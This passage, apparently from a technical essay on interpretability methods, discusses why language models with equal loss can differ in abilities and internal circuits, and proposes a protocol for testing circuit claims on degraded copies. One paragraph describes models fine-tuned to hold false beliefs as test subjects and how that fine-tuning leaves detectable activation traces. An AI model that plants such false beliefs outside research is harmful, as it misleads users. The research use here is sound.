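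Both studies held the data, the tokeniser and most of the training method fixed, but Xia and colleagues still found text that models with equal perplexity predicted differently. They generated it by subtracting a large model's token probabilities from a small one's, which gave grammatical sentences that made little sense. All the models became better at predicting this text early in training, but the larger ones later became worse, while the smallest did not.

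### Equal loss with unequal abilities

Loss is an average, so very different predictions can produce the same value. Suppose network A gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 in one place and 0.1 in another, network B does the reverse, and network C gives it 0.3 in both. All three have an average loss of 1.204 nats.

Models that make the same predictions can also have different internal representations. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using text from an artificial grammar for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196 nats. They trained networks to fill in missing words, then fitted linear probes to the activations to identify grammatical categories in a sentence.

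| Source of the activations | Loss (nats) | Probe accuracy, task A | Probe accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm the probes | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The two trained networks had the same architecture, with 235 million weights, and almost the same loss. The lookup table had the best possible loss but the worst probe results. A researcher who probed the second network instead of the first would underestimate how clearly the first represents grammar.

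Liu and colleagues also describe two mechanisms that solve the same bracket task with zero loss. The task is to identify the one hidden bracket in a string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. One network uses two neurons that add up the visible brackets to find which kind is missing. The other uses many neurons with random weights and combines their outputs so that the total is right for every string. Ablating one of the two counting neurons would cause errors on every string where that neuron is active, whereas ablating one of the many random neurons should do little. The same experiment would therefore suggest a compact circuit in the first network and no circuit in the second. Only the counting network's neurons are useful for the related task of measuring how unbalanced an arbitrary string is.

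Du and colleagues reply that such results apply to networks close to the lowest possible loss, while large language models are far from it. They add that Liu and colleagues studied networks after further fitting, not their answers to prompts. But more recent work has found mismatches in ordinary language models too, mostly after changes that Du and colleagues had not tested:

- *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a model of 64 wide layers with one of 256 narrow layers, trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The shallower model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on tasks.
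- *Nexus* (2026) reports better task performance at nearly the same loss after a change to the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates.
- *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds that models with similar loss sometimes differ after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, and that the model with the lower loss sometimes does worse.

Changing the architecture can matter less than changing the training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that the training data largely determines how a model's loss translates into performance on other data. Llama-type transformers and Mamba models trained on the same data gave closely matched results. But Mamba has no attention heads, so it can't have the same head-level circuits as a transformer, even when their scores are similar.

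Equal task scores are weak evidence when the models are very small. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compares two networks of 130 million weights whose losses differed by 0.017. They averaged 41.7% and 42.0% accuracy on seven tasks, with most differences within the noise. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that lower loss helps overall at 150 million weights, but it had to drop five of its ten tasks because they couldn't distinguish the models.

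All these studies compare networks produced by training alone. Damaging a trained network probably leads to larger mismatches, since some methods damage it very unevenly. For instance, K-FAC editing reduced OLMo-2's mathematical performance by about a third but barely affected its logical reasoning, and there is no reason to expect the same imbalance in an earlier checkpoint with the same loss.

### Stating damage as training compute

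When Gao and colleagues equate GPT-4 containing their SAE with a model trained on a tenth of the compute, they are also matching networks by loss. The conversion needs a scaling curve, which shows how loss falls as developers spend more compute on models of the same kind. Such curves usually follow a power law:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here C is the compute, L_∞ the lowest achievable loss, and C₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. If inserting the SAE raises the loss from L to L′, the equivalent share of compute is

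$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L - L_\infty}{L' - L_\infty}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose a model's loss is 1 nat above the lowest achievable loss, L_∞, and the SAE adds 0.12 nats. With α = 0.05, the degraded model matches one trained with 10% of the original compute. With α = 0.1, the figure is 32%. If α is 0.05 but the original model is only 0.5 nats above L_∞, the figure is just over 1%. The estimate therefore depends on how accurate the curve is. A developer who has trained a series of smaller models on the same data can read the equivalent compute from their losses without estimating L_∞.

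Unlike loss recovered, this measure needs no baseline, and it makes a small rise in loss easier to interpret. But GPT-4 with an SAE doesn't necessarily work like the smaller model. GPT-4's weights are all still in place, and the layers before the SAE compute exactly what they did without it. The smaller model may lack some of those computations, and it has nothing like the SAE's reconstruction errors.

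Gao and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between GPT-4's predictions with and without the SAE. This divergence is sensitive to changes in the predictions that leave the average loss the same. In the earlier example with two possible tokens at each position, networks A and B have equal losses, but the divergence between them is 1.76 nats. A researcher can also measure the KL divergence between a target model and any degraded copy that uses the same tokens.

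### Simplified copies on unfamiliar inputs

Even a copy whose predictions match the target's on ordinary inputs can differ on other inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks learned to close brackets correctly in almost any new arrangement, and in about 75% of cases at greater depths. The first layer computed each position's nesting depth, and the second attended to the most recent bracket still open at that depth.

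The study compared the original networks with versions in which the second layer's attention was simplified in one of three ways. The first keeps only the main directions of the vectors that determine attention, the second replaces each of these vectors with the nearest of a few typical ones, and the third makes the head attend only to the token with the highest attention score.

With four directions, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements, but it often gave a different answer on unfamiliar ones, where the original was still almost always right. With eight directions, the simplified network failed at depths of 11 and 12, which the original could handle. The main directions represented coarse properties, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and the original needed finer distinctions to generalise.

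Attending only to the top-scoring token had the opposite effect. This copy matched the original except at greater depths, where it did slightly better. The original sometimes identified the right bracket but spread too much attention over other tokens. A researcher would overestimate how well the original generalises by studying only this copy, and underestimate it by studying only the four-direction copy.

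Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer code models trained on Java. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest effect came from a head that seemed to be an induction head. On names that had already appeared in the code, simplifying this one head reduced agreement with the original to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference, possibly because human-written code contains other clues that reveal which bracket comes next.

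One explanation is that the main directions come from familiar data, so they omit anything that matters only for unfamiliar data. A network can also represent an important feature weakly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports an experiment in which a network that kept only two directions still identified an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

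These were small networks, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They expect simplifying a whole circuit could have larger effects. Degradation methods that use text to decide what to keep, such as K-FAC editing and most pruning of language models, could have the same weakness. A degraded copy doesn't have to match the target everywhere, since its purpose is to remove interference. But if researchers conclude from the copy that a mechanism handles only familiar cases, or all cases, they should test that conclusion on the target with new kinds of input.

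The way researchers produce a test model can also leave traces in its activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models fine-tuned to have known peculiarities, such as false beliefs about baking. The average change in activations over the first five tokens of unrelated web text was often enough to reveal the topic of the fine-tuning. An interpretability method might seem to work on such a model only because it detects this trace. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. Degraded copies need a similar comparison of their average activations with the target's on random text, because a large constant shift would be a product of the degradation.

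### One circuit in four degraded models

The bracket example from earlier sections can show how much depends on the choice of network. In this invented case, the target model has a loss of 3.00 nats, and ablating six of its heads reduces its bracket accuracy from 92% to 35%, where chance is 25%. The researchers repeat the ablation on four networks, each with a loss of 3.50 nats on the same text. The small network has no counterparts of the six heads, so they search it for bracket heads using the same method as on the target and ablate those.

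| Network | Bracket accuracy, heads intact | After ablation | Share of above-guessing accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 84% | 33% | 86% |
| Tempered sample | 86% | 34% | 85% |
| Pruned copy | 88% | 80% | 13% |
| Small network | 80% | 41% | 71% |

On other text, ablating the heads raises each network's loss by less than 0.05 nats. The effect on bracket closing therefore persists in the checkpoint and the tempered sample but not in the pruned copy, which still closes brackets well without the heads.

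The next table lists every possible outcome for the three copies that come from the target's own training run or weights, assuming that each copy can close brackets and that the ablation does little other damage.

| Checkpoint | Tempered sample | Pruned copy | What follows | Remaining rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | Survives | The heads probably belong to a real bracket circuit | A fault of the ablation method itself; interference that is easy to learn, efficient and resistant to pruning |
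| Survives | Survives | Disappears | The circuit is probably real, but the pruned copy closes brackets in another way | The ablation disturbs the real circuit through connections that pruning has cut |
| Survives | Disappears | Survives | The heads may be one of several routes, and the sample uses another | Interference from an inefficient circuit; an unlucky sample |
| Disappears | Survives | Survives | The heads probably took over the task later in training | Interference that developed late but resists noise and pruning |
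| Survives | Disappears | Disappears | The heads may have been an early circuit that the target now uses alongside others | Interference that is easy to learn but inefficient |
| Disappears | Survives | Disappears | Very little, until more samples agree | Chance; a sampling run that reached a different solution; a late circuit that pruning damages |
| Disappears | Disappears | Survives | Very little: pruning may have removed backups and made these heads essential | Adjusted weights that created a new dependence; interference that pruning leaves in place |
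| Disappears | Disappears | Disappears | Interference or general damage probably explains the original result | A real circuit whose work other components do in each of the copies |

Results from the small network don't change these conclusions about the six heads. Finding bracket heads there too would support the broader claim that transformers tend to close brackets with a few dedicated heads, most strongly if the effect also survives in all three copies. If the effect disappears in all three copies but the search still finds bracket heads in the small network, the researchers should suspect the search, because it may find "bracket heads" in any network. If the search finds none in the small network, that network may be too shallow for the target's algorithm or may use a different one.

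In the invented result, the researchers would next find which components close brackets in the pruned copy and ablate those components in the target. If the target's bracket accuracy falls too, the target probably has a second route for closing brackets. If it doesn't, pruning may have created or strengthened that route.

A second success is weaker evidence if it depends on the same conditions as the first. With the invented pass rates used earlier (80% for real circuits, 10% for artefacts), one pass raises the probability that a circuit is real from 50% to 89%. A second pass raises it to 98% if the tests are independent, but adds nothing if everything that passes one test also passes the other. Testing on a checkpoint and a tempered sample is closer to the independent case because they remove different things, whereas testing on two checkpoints close together in training adds little.

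### Combining dials with opposite biases

One kind of degradation may not be enough to isolate a behaviour if some interfering circuits are more complex or harder to learn than the one under study and others are less efficient. Vaintrob suggests combining an early checkpoint, to exclude the first group, with tempered sampling, to exclude the second. A network with fewer layers could replace the early checkpoint. Either combination should leave only circuits that are both simple and efficient enough to remain.

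This invented example uses a checkpoint from step 20,000 and tempered sampling at nβ = 10,000. With that sampling, a circuit survives only if it lowers the loss by at least about 0.0009 nats per unit of complexity.

| Behaviour | Learned by step | Loss saved per unit of complexity (nats) | Checkpoint only | Tempering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word pairs | 1,000 | 0.01 | Present | Present | Present |
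| Stock legal phrases | 5,000 | 0.00002 | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Closing brackets | 10,000 | 0.0025 | Present | Present | Present |
| Tracking indentation | 60,000 | 0.004 | Absent | Present | Absent |

If both legal phrases and indentation interfere with the bracket experiment, only combining the two dials removes both. Even the combination leaves word pairs, which are easy to learn and efficient. It therefore doesn't isolate a band in every respect, because any interference that is easier to learn and more efficient than the target circuit will survive.

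Tempered sampling includes training steps, so during a long run the network could begin to learn the behaviours that the researchers excluded by going back to step 20,000. They should test the sampled network for these behaviours and, if any have returned, use a higher temperature or a stronger pull towards the checkpoint's weights.

Using the checkpoint in place of the target and sampling both add to the loss. If the checkpoint has a loss of 3.20 nats and the researchers want 3.50, sampling can add only 0.30 nats. They should also test the checkpoint without sampling, and the target with sampling alone at 3.50 nats. Without these comparisons, they can't tell whether the checkpoint or the sampling changed the result.

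Vaintrob assumes that short training favours simple, memorised circuits, but the checkpoint results showed that this depends on the task. For language models, it is safer to describe the two dials as removing what is hard to learn and what is inefficient, and to leave open whether either is memorised.

### A reporting protocol

The evidence above suggests the following procedure for any claim that relies on a degraded model.

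1. Choose the dials, the loss levels and the definition of survival before seeing any results. If artefacts pass each test 10% of the time, an artefact has a 34% chance of passing at least one of four independent tests. Vaintrob's advice to degrade until the effect is about to disappear requires looking at the results first. The researcher can follow it on one set of prompts and samples, then run the reported test on another.

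2. Use at least two degradations with different biases, such as a late checkpoint and tempered sampling. Add a separately trained network only if the claim concerns an algorithm and not particular components.

3. Match the loss on the same held-out text. If the networks use different tokenisers, compare the loss per character. A loss of 3.0 nats per token is 0.75 per character when tokens average four characters, while 2.4 nats per token is 0.80 when they average three, so the second network is actually worse. To reduce the effect of scaled-up output scores, which *Dmitry’s Koan* warns about, the researcher can multiply each network's scores by whatever single factor gives it the lowest loss, and match the losses afterwards.

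4. Report performance on the task beside the loss, before and after the intervention, and set a minimum below which the test doesn't count. Include inputs of an unfamiliar kind, and state how often the copy and the target give the same answer.

5. Repeat the experiment on several independent samples or seeds. If an effect appears in five out of five samples, the true survival rate could still be as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Twenty out of twenty would raise that limit to 86%. For checkpoints, use runs with other seeds where they exist.

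6. Run a randomised control if the method could give a positive result on a network that can't do the task. Randomising all layers at once avoids the dispute over the order of randomisation, and keeping each matrix's trained scale avoids mistaking weight size for learning.

7. Publish the result for every dial, level and sample, including those where the effect disappeared or the network failed the minimum for the task.

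8. Return to the target and test whatever the degraded models suggested, such as a backup route or a predicted error on long inputs.
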